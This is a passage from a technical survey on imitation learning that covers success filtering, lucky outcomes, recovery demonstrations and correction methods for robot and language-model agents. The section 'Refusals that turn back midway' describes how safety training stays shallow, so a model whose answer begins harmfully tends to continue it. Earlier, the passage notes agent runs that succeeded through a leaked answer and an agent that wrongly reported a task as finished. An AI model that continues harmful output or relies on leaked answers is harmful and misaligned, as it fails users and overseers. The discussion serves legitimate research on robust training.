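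The robomimic results fit this picture. The learner with memory apparently lost little by copying weaker operators, so 100 more recordings from the worse ones still raised its success by 7 points. *Good in Bad* also found a limit to useful filtering in its nut task, where success peaked when the program removed 40 of the 140 subtasks and fell when it removed more.

The variety of recordings can matter as well as their number. People with different habits visit different states, and a learner trained on those states is less likely to fail when it drifts. This is one reason a mixed dataset can beat a uniformly polished one. In robomimic, all 300 recordings beat the best 100, though the mixed set was also three times as large. With 200 recordings each, the single proficient operator's data was better than any mixture. Variety itself helps mainly when it covers states that the learner will reach.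 For example, the learner in Sriraman and colleagues' work sometimes learned faster from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE may reduce the range of states the learner has learned to handle. They recommend training on broad data first and filtering only for the final stage, when the aim is to perform one task reliably.

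## What selecting on success removes from the data

A success filter changes which actions a dataset contains, as well as how many recordings remain. Suppose a driver takes the main road on 70% of trips and arrives on time on 60% of those. On the other 30%, the driver takes a back road and is on time 90% of the time. Out of 100 trips, 42 on the main road and 27 on the back road are on time. If an engineer keeps only these 69 trips, the back road's share rises from 30% to 39%, and a clone will take it that often. In general, if π₀ is the policy that produced the recordings, a clone of the successful ones learns

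$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

Filtering on success multiplies each action's original share in a state by the chance of success after that action, divided by the average chance of success in that state.

The driver's clone arrives on time on 72% of trips, and the driver on 69%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that with unlimited recordings from one policy, a clone of the successes never succeeds less often than that policy. But the gain can be tiny. If an expert takes two actions equally often, and one succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, cloning only the successes once closes just 1% of the gap to the best policy.

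The guarantee compares the clone with whatever mixture of behavior produced the recordings. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that pools attempts at two tasks, then learns each task from all the attempts that happened to achieve it. The resulting policies get about 13% less reward than the original ones because pooling mixes in actions meant for the other task.

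### Selecting for luck

Russo's guarantee is about the chance of passing the filter, which may not be what the user cares about. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing. If the experts gamble half the time, winning gambles make up 10% of all trajectories. Keeping the top 10% therefore leaves only gambles, and the clone gambles every time. It wins 10 twice as often as the experts did, as guaranteed, but it earns 2 on average, while the experts earned 3.5.

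| Trajectories kept | Share of gambles among them | Clone's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 3.5 |
| The top 60%, which are all those that paid anything | 17% | 4.5 |
| Each with a probability proportional to its payoff | 29% | 4.1 |
| The top 10% | 100% | 2 |
| Only safe play | 0% | 5 |

A mild filter helps because it removes the losing gambles and keeps all the safe play. Russo recommends the proportional rule as a faithful version of selection. It keeps every 10, half of the 5s and none of the zeros, and with unlimited data it never lowers the average payoff. Russo also simulated a similar choice among 100 options, where one reliably paid about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but often paid close to 0 or 1. Fairly high thresholds picked out the reliable option and did better than the proportional rule, but very high thresholds favored the volatile options and made the policy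 worse than before.

More data doesn't solve this problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always pays 1, while another pays 1 half the time but has an average loss of 2.5. A policy cloned from every trajectory that paid exactly 1 still takes the bad gamble a third of the time and loses an average of 0.17 per game.

A return-conditioned policy trains on all trajectories, with each one's final score as an extra input, and is given a high target score when it acts. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to cloning only the trajectories that reached the target. In a simplified version of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with random new tiles, a return-conditioned policy won at most 57% of games, and training on twenty times as much data didn't help.

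Paster and colleagues' own method won 81%. It groups trajectories by how the player behaved, so that the groups are independent of the random events, and then labels each trajectory with its group's average score. In the example above, every gamble would be labeled 2 and every safe choice 5, so selecting the highest label would select the safe choice.

### When selection is sound

Paster and colleagues prove that a learner can reliably reproduce a selected outcome only if selection leaves the odds of chance events unchanged. Given the history so far and the latest action, each possible next state must be as likely among the selected trajectories as among all trajectories. The top 10% of trajectories fail this test because every gamble in them wins, while only a fifth of all gambles do.

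*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), gives a bound for cloning the top share of trajectories. Let g be the lowest total reward that passes the filter, and let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the world responds in an unusual way. Let α be a probability of passing the filter that every starting state at least reaches. With a reward of up to 1 per step and unlimited data, the clone's average reward satisfies

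$$g - \text{average reward} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

If the world is fully predictable, ε is zero and the clone earns at least g on average. For the gamble, with payoffs divided by 10, ε is 0.2 and α is 0.1, so the bound is 2.4, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible reward is 1.

The condition on α matters because success can also come from the luck of an easy start. Suppose half the recorded tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. If only successes are kept, hard tasks make up just a tenth of the data. Keeping an equal number of successes from each task would restore the balance, but tasks the expert never completed would still be missing.

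Strict selection can also require many recordings, because long recordings without a mistake are rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a fully predictable task in which the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of individual actions can avoid this by combining the good start of one recording with the good ending of another, where a filter on whole recordings would discard both.

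When a language model only writes text, its environment contains no chance events, because each token just extends the existing text. Russo points out that selection therefore can't favor lucky draws from the environment. But the model can still guess. If it guesses on four-option questions, a success filter keeps the quarter of the guesses that were right, and the clone learns to guess on new questions, again getting a quarter of them right. *ClawTrack* (2026) tries to exclude agents' lucky successes by keeping a run only if the result is correct and an automatic grader gives its steps an average score of at least 0.65.

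### Three filters and the repairs they leave

Choosing only successful recordings can also remove examples of how to recover from a mistake. Suppose an expert slips on 1% of the steps in a 50-step task and immediately repairs 80% of the slips. A recording is successful if the expert repairs every slip in it. About 60% of recordings have no slips. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 recordings.

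| Selection | Trajectories kept | Slips in them | Successful repairs in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Success filter | 905 | 363 | 363 |
| Filter for flawless runs | 605 | 0 | 0 |
| A more skilled expert, who slips on 0.1% of steps | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |

Keeping only flawless runs removes every repair from the data. A filter that keeps all successful runs retains most of the repairs that worked, losing only the 37 in runs that failed because of another slip. Hiring the more skilled expert cuts the number of repairs by nine tenths before any filtering.

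Filtering for success removes few slips, because most runs that contain a slip still succeed. The slip rate in the data falls only from 1% to 0.8%, by the formula at the start of this section. Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *GeoDisaster* for agents that analyze satellite images of disasters. A successful run can contain rule violations that later steps made up for, and they argue that copying the whole run teaches the learner to tolerate violations.

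Step selection can avoid this by showing the learner the slip but training it only on the repair. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) does this for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It trains on correct steps from both successful and failed runs and uses the earlier steps, including the wrong ones, only as context. *VeriGraph* (2026) also keeps a flawed history if the next step corrects or works around the flaw. In the example above, selecting steps this way would keep all 400 repairs as training targets and none of the slips.

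Selecting by outcome can also keep successful runs that a learner should not copy and discard useful work from failed ones. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, notes that a successful run may have relied on a leaked answer, while a failed one may show good diagnosis and recovery. The paper therefore uses a language model to review how each agent worked, and excludes runs in which the agent persistently ignored feedback or repeated actions that had no effect.

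*CLEANER* (2026) instead edits the mistakes out. When an agent's code fails, the agent sees the error and writes a corrected version, which replaces the failed code in the record, so the agent appears to have solved the task without difficulty. The method is meant for reinforcement learning, where the aim is to reward sound reasoning rather than repeated cycles of errors and fixes. If these records were used for cloning, they would give the learner no more examples of repair than flawless runs would.

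### Actions the clone never tries

Cloning can also lose actions by chance, even without filtering. If an expert takes a certain action on 10% of visits to a state, there is a 35% chance that ten recorded visits will not include it. If each state is learned separately, the cloning objective then favors a policy that never takes that action. A filter that keeps only three of the ten visits, regardless of the action taken, raises the chance of losing the action to 73%.

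Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study how this affects later reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning methods let the cloned policy act and then strengthen the actions that worked, so they can't strengthen an action the policy never tries. If the clone is a hundredth as likely as the expert to take an action, it needs about a hundred times as many attempts to try it as often. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct tasks in which the clone may never take an action it needs to match the expert, in which case practice with the clone can't reveal what that action would achieve. Before reinforcement learning, the clone still performs about as well as any method can guarantee from recordings alone, so testing it then may not reveal the problem.

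In the gambling example, the top-10% clone never plays safe, so if it then practices using only its own actions, it will never discover the safe option's payoff of 5. Repeated selection with the proportional rule instead reduces gambles to 29% of choices after one round and 1% after five. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that such repeated selection approaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took. Each round multiplies the old probabilities, so an action that starts with zero probability never gains any.

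Wagenmaker and colleagues keep more actions available where the recordings leave doubt. If the recordings show n visits to a state with A possible actions, and the expert took action a on n_a of them, their estimate of its probability is

$$\frac{n_a+1}{n+A}$$

If a state has four possible actions and appears ten times in the recordings, an action that the expert never took there gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. After 1,000 visits without that action, its probability is only 0.1%. Mixing this estimate with the ordinary clone provably gives the same performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant. Adding the same amount of randomness in every state would be less efficient, because it would also disturb the learner where the recordings make the right action clear.

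For robots, the new method trains several predictors on resampled versions of the recordings and adds more noise to the recorded actions where the predictors disagree. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, its policy succeeded 23.5% of the time before practice, compared with 22.2% for ordinary cloning. After 1,000 practice attempts to learn which actions tend to succeed, each policy chose the best of several sampled actions at every step. The success rate rose to 55.1% with the new method, 43.1% with equal noise everywhere and 33.1% with ordinary cloning. On two tasks with a real robot, after 100 practice attempts, the new method succeeded in 29 of 40 trials and cloning in 15 of 40.

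Gains were smaller on some simpler tasks. The experiments didn't filter any recordings, so they show how much harm losing variety can do, but not how much variety a filter removes. That harm matters mainly if training continues after cloning.

### Fewer slips or better repairs

Although a filter for flawless runs removes all the repairs, it can still produce the better learner, because a learner trained on cleaner data may slip less. If each slip is either repaired at once or fatal, a learner completes the 50-step task with probability

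$$\left(1 - \text{slip rate} \times (1 - \text{repair rate})\right)^{50}$$

Suppose a learner trained on all successful runs slips on 0.8% of steps and repairs 80% of those slips, so it succeeds 92% of the time. A learner trained only on flawless runs that can't repair its slips does better if it slips on less than 0.16% of steps. At 0.1% it succeeds 95% of the time, but at 0.5% only 78%. The recordings alone don't determine which of these slip rates the second learner will have.

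Cleaner data often helps, as the gains from filtering in the previous section show. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), a language model trained on 6,000 successful command-line runs scored 33.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Training on all 10,000 runs, including the failures, gave 28.2. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) still warns that keeping only successes can remove the interactions that teach diagnosis and adaptation. The experiment doesn't contradict this warning, because a success filter keeps runs that recovered from a mistake, and it didn't test keeping only flawless runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), covered in the next section, compares successful and recovery trajectories directly.

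*Agentic-Teacher* (2026) found that variety and filtering both improved how well a simulated robot learned. The training trajectories came from control programs and were very smooth and repetitive, and a learner trained on them never succeeded. Success reached 81% after the researchers added noise to the trajectories, and 89% after they also removed idle moments. By then the data covered a wider range of situations, and a final filter that cut the trajectories from 120 to 110 raised success to 95%.

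A filter can also help with one part of a task and hurt another. In a real-robot test, *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) removed recordings whose instructions didn't match the movement. Average success rose from 73.8% to 78.8%, but only 40% of attempts to place an object succeeded, which the paper attributes to having fewer examples of fine control.

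Keeping repairs in the data also has a drawback. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) found that robots trained on corrections made after an error often performed recovery movements when nothing was wrong. Robots trained on interventions made before an error did this less often. The comparison included only successful attempts, so it doesn't show whether the unnecessary movements caused failures.

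To decide what to filter for a given task, one would train learners on the unfiltered data, on each filtered version, and on random selections of the same size as each filtered version. The random selections separate the effect of choosing certain recordings from the effect of having fewer. One would then let the learners act and measure:

- how often they slip while the task is going well;
- how often they recover, both from their own slips and from a fixed set of failed states;
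- how often they attempt repairs when nothing is wrong;
- how often they succeed from a normal start, on easy and hard tasks separately;
- how well they do after the same amount of reinforcement learning, if any will follow.

When chance affects the outcome, one should also repeat the selected behavior several times from the same starting state to check that it scores well on average and didn't just succeed once by luck.

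The success rate from a normal start is the most direct measure, but reliably distinguishing 92% from 95% takes over 1,000 attempts per learner. Starting the learners in failed states can show much sooner that one lacks the ability to recover, since a few dozen attempts are enough to distinguish a learner that repairs 80% of its slips from one that repairs almost none.

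## Language-model agents trained on curated demonstrations

A language-model agent's mistakes can damage the files or web pages it works on, and they also stay in the text it reads before each turn. Recent experiments separate the harm these mistakes do from the effect of a long history. Some also compare agents trained on successful runs with agents trained on recoveries.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

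Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task to test execution, their term for carrying out a plan, without requiring planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of common five-letter words. In the simplest version, it then receives one word per turn, which tells it what to look up. It adds that word's number to a running total and writes down the new total.

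They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If every turn succeeded with the same probability p, the chance of a flawless run would fall to one half after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

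turns. This is 69 turns for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which looks like slow progress on a short test, can therefore make the possible task ten times as long.

The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, so they did worse than they would have if they had kept their first-turn accuracy. Mistakes carried forward in the running total don't explain the drop, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Later turns are also no harder than earlier ones.

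To separate the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's history with an artificial one of the same length and format, in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. Accuracy had declined by turn 100 even when the history contained no mistakes, and it dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose. They call the effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.

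Larger models solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted mistakes grew. This may be because a model trained to predict text learns to continue whatever pattern it sees, and larger models do this better. A page of sums with many errors was probably written by someone careless, so more errors are a reasonable prediction. The slot machine learner of Ortega and colleagues made a similar error when it treated its own choices as evidence of what an expert knew.

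This effect is different from the decline in performance on longer inputs that many other studies report. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists several of these studies, including one in which accuracy fell even when the added text was only blank space. A model that handles long inputs better would address that decline, but an agent that conditions on its own mistakes needs either fewer mistakes in its history or training that teaches it not to continue them.

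### Reasoning and shorter histories

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer, did not show self-conditioning in this task. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation, and the history omits the model's earlier reasoning, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Asking ordinary models to reason in writing did not remove self-conditioning.

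Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once, whereas GPT-5, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025, managed 2,176.

Telling the models to check earlier work helped less. Gemma3 models that recalculated their total at each turn did better at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the check.

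Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, and it kept going longer with shorter windows. But this task suits the remedy unusually well because the latest total contains all the earlier information the model needs, whereas an agent repairing software may need to remember a test result from 30 turns earlier.

Removing a mistake from the history can also remove the information that it was a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. This happened mostly because the failed call's exact wording was in the context, where the model could copy it. However, deleting the failed attempt and trying again left task success unchanged and made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most probable action will choose the same action again in the same context.

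### How mistakes cluster in real runs

The running sum shows that mistakes in the history can cause more mistakes, but gives little indication of how often this happens in practical work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents that repaired software, operated computers or analyzed scientific data. Every step in the software and computer-operation runs had human-checked labels.

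| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Mistakes were therefore more than ten times as frequent after a wrong step as after a correct one. These figures don't show how much of the difference the first mistake causes, because mistakes also cluster on hard tasks and in weak agents. Sinha and colleagues also examined recorded failures and judged that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failed runs on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a shopping site and 48% on household tasks in a text game. They warn that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such tasks are wrong.

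The clusters are also short. If each step's correctness depended only on the previous step's, a series of wrong steps would average 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in computer use. But returning to sensible steps doesn't undo the earlier errors. An agent that has read the wrong year's sales figures may then add them up correctly and save the total in the right place. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

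Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. Agents repairing software overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from errors the game reported, though often after much trial and error. They were weaker at preparing for later stages and at remembering details when no error message prompted them.

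Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that demonstrations of recovery should continue until the task is finished instead of stopping at the first successful correction.

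### Human recordings with the mistakes left in

Many datasets for computer-use agents include only demonstrations in which every step is correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped this rule in *OpenCUA* because they believed it limits a model's ability to detect and repair errors. For their dataset, AgentNet, they recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard as people performed 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, on their own Windows, macOS and Ubuntu computers. AgentNet is still curated, because reviewers checked every task, rejected those with fewer than five steps, and graded tasks by how clear, varied and complex they were.

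The recordings also contained a misleading clue, as in the brake light example. In an image taken at the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a learner could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore paired each click with an image from before the person started moving the mouse.

A model trained to clone only screens and actions from about 27,000 recordings completed just 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work. Wang and colleagues then added written reasoning to every step. A language model compared the screen before and after each action and judged whether the action was correct and necessary. If it wasn't, the language model wrote an explanation and training skipped that action, which is a form of step selection. The language model also had this explanation when it wrote the reasoning for the next step, so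 that reasoning could mention the mistake and how to correct it.

To measure how much this reasoning helped, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 recordings with two versions of the text. The model completed 11.5% of OSWorld tasks with the shorter reasoning from an earlier project and 15.3% with the new reasoning, a gain of about 14 of the 369 tasks. They suspect that better self-correction explains the gain, but the new text also contained more planning and more notes about earlier steps. Training on a version with the planning and notes but without the reflections on mistakes would have tested their explanation more directly.

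OpenCUA-72B, the largest OpenCUA model, completed 39.0% of the tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld when allowed 15 steps, 44.9% when allowed 50, and 45.0% when allowed 100. The last 50 steps added almost nothing partly because most of the tasks need fewer than 50, but the researchers also found that agents often spend the extra steps repeating themselves because they don't recognize their own mistakes.

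People also make different mistakes from agents. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, traced 619 failed runs by six agents to the decision that caused each failure. Execution slips, such as a click in the wrong place, caused 19.1% of the failures. Most of the others came from bad plans, misread information or stopping at the wrong time. Execution slips make up an estimated 84.3% of the human mistakes in AgentNet. Demonstrations can therefore contain many human mistakes but few examples of the repairs a learner will need.

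### Taking over a failed run

Hu and colleagues built a test from the agents' own failures. They joined short tasks into longer ones, so that a value found in one application became an input in another. Because a program had calculated the correct value at every stage, they could locate the first harmful mistake that the agent never undid. Experts repaired any earlier, unrelated mistakes, so that each history had only one cause of failure.

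They then restored the computer to its state right after the mistake, and to its states 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps later if the run lasted that long. This gave 2,250 starting points across 100 tasks. At each one, an agent receives the task and the history and continues for up to 100 steps, without being told that anything is wrong.

The median delay before a mistake became evident was 17 steps. Of the mistakes that became evident, 60% did so only at the last step. In one run, the user wanted their usual salad order, but the agent failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued as though it had. The error became evident only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

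The agents recovered poorly from their own failures. No agent recognized the inherited mistake in more than 44.0% of its runs at any starting point. Even with three attempts, the best agent, GPT 5.5, completed at most 25.5% of the tasks. Agents that performed well from a clean start did not necessarily recognize their mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original short tasks within three attempts but recognized at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% of the short tasks but recognized between 14% and 26% of its mistakes, although it almost never completed a task after taking over a failed run.

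Noticing a mistake helped little. Averaged over the six agents, individual runs succeeded 15.6% of the time when the agent had noticed the mistake and 12.2% when it hadn't. Agents often identified the problem but left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of its consequences.

These rates partly reflect how Hu and colleagues built the test. Each agent faced only tasks it had already failed, some of which may have been beyond its abilities. The awareness measure also covers only the agent's first few pieces of reasoning after it takes over, so it misses mistakes the agent noticed later.

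### Training on successes or on recoveries

In the same project, Hu and colleagues directly tested whether success-filtered demonstrations leave out something useful. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, on 8,577 recoveries from 377 tasks that were not in the test set. Each example gives the model the task and a history containing an undetected mistake, and trains it on a continuation that repairs the mistake and completes the task. For comparison, they trained the same model on successful runs of the same tasks, with the same total number of tokens.

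| Training data | Awareness of inherited mistakes | Partial credit after taking over | Full recovery | Success from a clean start | Success on unfamiliar web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Awareness, partial credit and full recovery are averages over the model's own failed runs. For full recovery and the two success rates, a task counts as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

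Both successful runs and recoveries improved every measure, but recoveries helped more. The two sets were the same size and came from the same tasks, so extra practice with the applications can't explain the difference. The clean-start results matter most in practice because agents normally start from an undamaged state. The gain in those results suggests that the model also makes mistakes in ordinary runs and now repairs more of them, although the researchers did not count repairs in those runs.

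The larger gain in awareness is limited evidence that the model got better at detecting mistakes. Every state in the recovery test contains a mistake, so a model that simply assumed mistakes more often would also score higher. Robots trained on corrections sometimes made unnecessary repairs, and an agent could do the same. If this one did, the harm was too small to cancel the benefit, since success from clean starts rose.

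Full recovery remained rare even after the training. The model never completed a task when it took control 20 or more steps after the mistake. It did better on failures by stronger agents. When it took control right after one of Kimi-K3's mistakes, for example, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3. This advantage disappeared when it started later, perhaps because the screen that showed the mistake was no longer among the 20 most recent images.

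The recoveries also came from models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B generated most of the recoveries it was trained on, with the help of hints. The first hint named the faulty step, and later ones added the evidence and the affected data. Qwen made up to eight attempts with each hint before a stronger model made one. A program kept the first continuation that completed the task, and the researchers removed the hints before training.

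The model that wrote the repair therefore had information that the learner lacks. As with the four doors, the learner may copy a direct repair without learning how to search for the mistake. Hu and colleagues deleted text that came from the hints, but an agent that opens the right file at once may still be relying on a hint. This could help explain why awareness improved so much more than full recovery, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

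### Failures that announce themselves

An error message makes a tool failure obvious, so recovery from failed tools should be easier to learn. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed replies into recorded tool use and had GPT-5 write the recoveries. The full system also looks up the most similar failure in a list of more than 55 examples and applies the recommended response. The table shows how often each version recovered from an inserted failure.

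| Model | No additional training | Successful runs only | Recovery training | Recovery training and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training on successful runs raised the task completion rate of all four models. Qwen's, for instance, rose from 37.5% to 60.4%. But the training barely changed the recovery rate of two models, and Qwen's fell slightly. An agent can evidently get much better at its normal work without getting better at handling failures.

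Three of the models improved greatly with recovery training. Llama did no better with it than with training on successful runs alone until the researchers added the lookup. The lookup improved recovery for every model, so some of the full system's improvement did not come from what the model learned from demonstrations. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results. The failures were faults in the tools, not the agent's own wrong decisions.

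### A second test in the terminal

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to recover from its own failures in command-line work. They let the model attempt tasks and saved the computer's state after each failed attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not on which hidden tests, so its demonstrations include the search for the mistake, which a hint may cut short.

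Xie and colleagues discarded recoveries that failed the tests, broke the rules of the task or repeated the same failed action at least three times. About 10,000 remained, and they used 6,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning. They then added reinforcement learning in one of two versions. The standard version starts every attempt from a clean state, while their own version also starts a fifth of its groups of attempts from states left by the current model's failures.

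| Training | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on recoveries | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with recovery | 34.8% |

Xie and colleagues' results agree with those of Hu and colleagues but are weaker evidence that recovery demonstrations help. Xie and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on an equal number of successful runs, so the first gain may come from imitating a stronger model on similar tasks. That gain is also only about five of the 89 test tasks. The comparison between the two kinds of reinforcement learning is more informative because both include practice on ordinary tasks. Their scores differ by about six tasks.

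The final model also improved on tests unrelated to repairing a computer's state. Its score on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from a general improvement in reasoning.

ReTerm also tells the model during recovery training that its previous attempt failed, whereas Hu and colleagues leave the model to detect the failure itself. ReTerm's training therefore gives the model practice in finding and fixing a fault, but less practice in noticing that there is one. After this training, the model recovered more often from all five kinds of error the researchers examined, but its recovery rates were still 32% or lower for every kind except errors in using commands.

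### Refusals that turn back midway

Safety training can leave a similar gap. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests partly by fine-tuning it on examples of good refusals. A typical refusal declines in its first few words, so the examples show how to begin an answer to a harmful request but not what to do if a harmful answer has already begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that such training mainly changes the opening of the answer. If something causes the answer to start harmfully instead of with a refusal, the model tends to continue it.

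One remedy was to add training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. These examples demonstrate how to recover from a harmful start, which ordinary refusals never contain. Models trained on them became considerably more resistant to several kinds of attack, though not immune.

Later work, such as *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), trains a model to mark its own unsafe text as discarded and restart the answer. This works for text because a program can withhold the discarded part from the user. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't undo the action this way, so it must also be trained to stop before taking such a step.

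## Correcting language-model agents on their own attempts

Recovery demonstrations start from a mistake that somebody has already found. DAgger doesn't require finding mistakes first, because the expert supplies an action for every state the learner reaches. With language-model agents, though, those actions are hard to check. If an expert suggests an action at turn 12 of a 40-turn software repair, tests can't be used to judge that action alone, because they only check whether the finished repair works. Researchers have adapted DAgger by changing what the expert provides and how long the learner and the expert each stay in control.

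### States, labels and signals

Li and colleagues, whose agents repair software, write the common training methods as one objective:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_s,\; a\sim p_a}\left[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here p_s determines which states the learner trains on, and p_a determines whose actions it trains on in those states. The weight w determines how strongly training raises the probability of an action, or lowers it if w is negative. In plain cloning, the expert provides both the states and the actions, and w is always 1.

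| Method | Who produces the states | Whose actions the learner trains on | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Expert | Expert's | All actions count equally |
| DAgger for agents | Learner and expert, taking turns at random | Expert's | All actions count equally |
| On-policy expert corrections | Learner first, then expert | Expert's, after the handover | All actions count equally if the result passes the tests |
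| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner's | Expert's score for each token |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner's | Outcome of the whole attempt |

The last two methods train the learner on its own actions, so in their basic form they can't teach it an action it never tries, whereas an expert's answer can show it a new one.

### Letting the expert finish the task

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, switch from learner to expert once per attempt:

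1. The learner starts a software repair, and a program picks a random turn between 0 and 30 for the handover.
2. The expert, a stronger model, takes over at that turn. It sees the whole history in its own format and isn't told that another model produced it.
3. The expert finishes the repair, and a program discards the attempt unless it passes all the tests.
4. The learner trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns stay in the history as context.

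In one attempt, the learner looked for a bug for 29 turns without finding it. The expert then took over, found the bug, wrote a patch and tested it. These takeovers happen at random, so the learner may have been doing well, whereas every takeover in CUA-Recovery followed a known mistake. The method doesn't have DAgger's guarantee, but tests can grade each attempt because the expert finishes it.

To see how far learners stray from the expert, Lauffer and colleagues took two learners that had already cloned Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran them and the expert 50 times each on ten repair problems. They used an embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the learners' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed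 close together throughout. The distance would grow somewhat even if the learner's behavior never got worse, because a history keeps every earlier difference, including harmless differences in style. The measurement shows that late in a task the learner is in states the expert's recordings hardly cover, but not how much this hurts its performance.

The training results give more direct evidence. The larger learner had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 of the expert's trajectories. The table shows how many tasks it solved after further training, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub.

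| Further training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 cloned trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 cloned trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 cloned trajectories | 40.0% |
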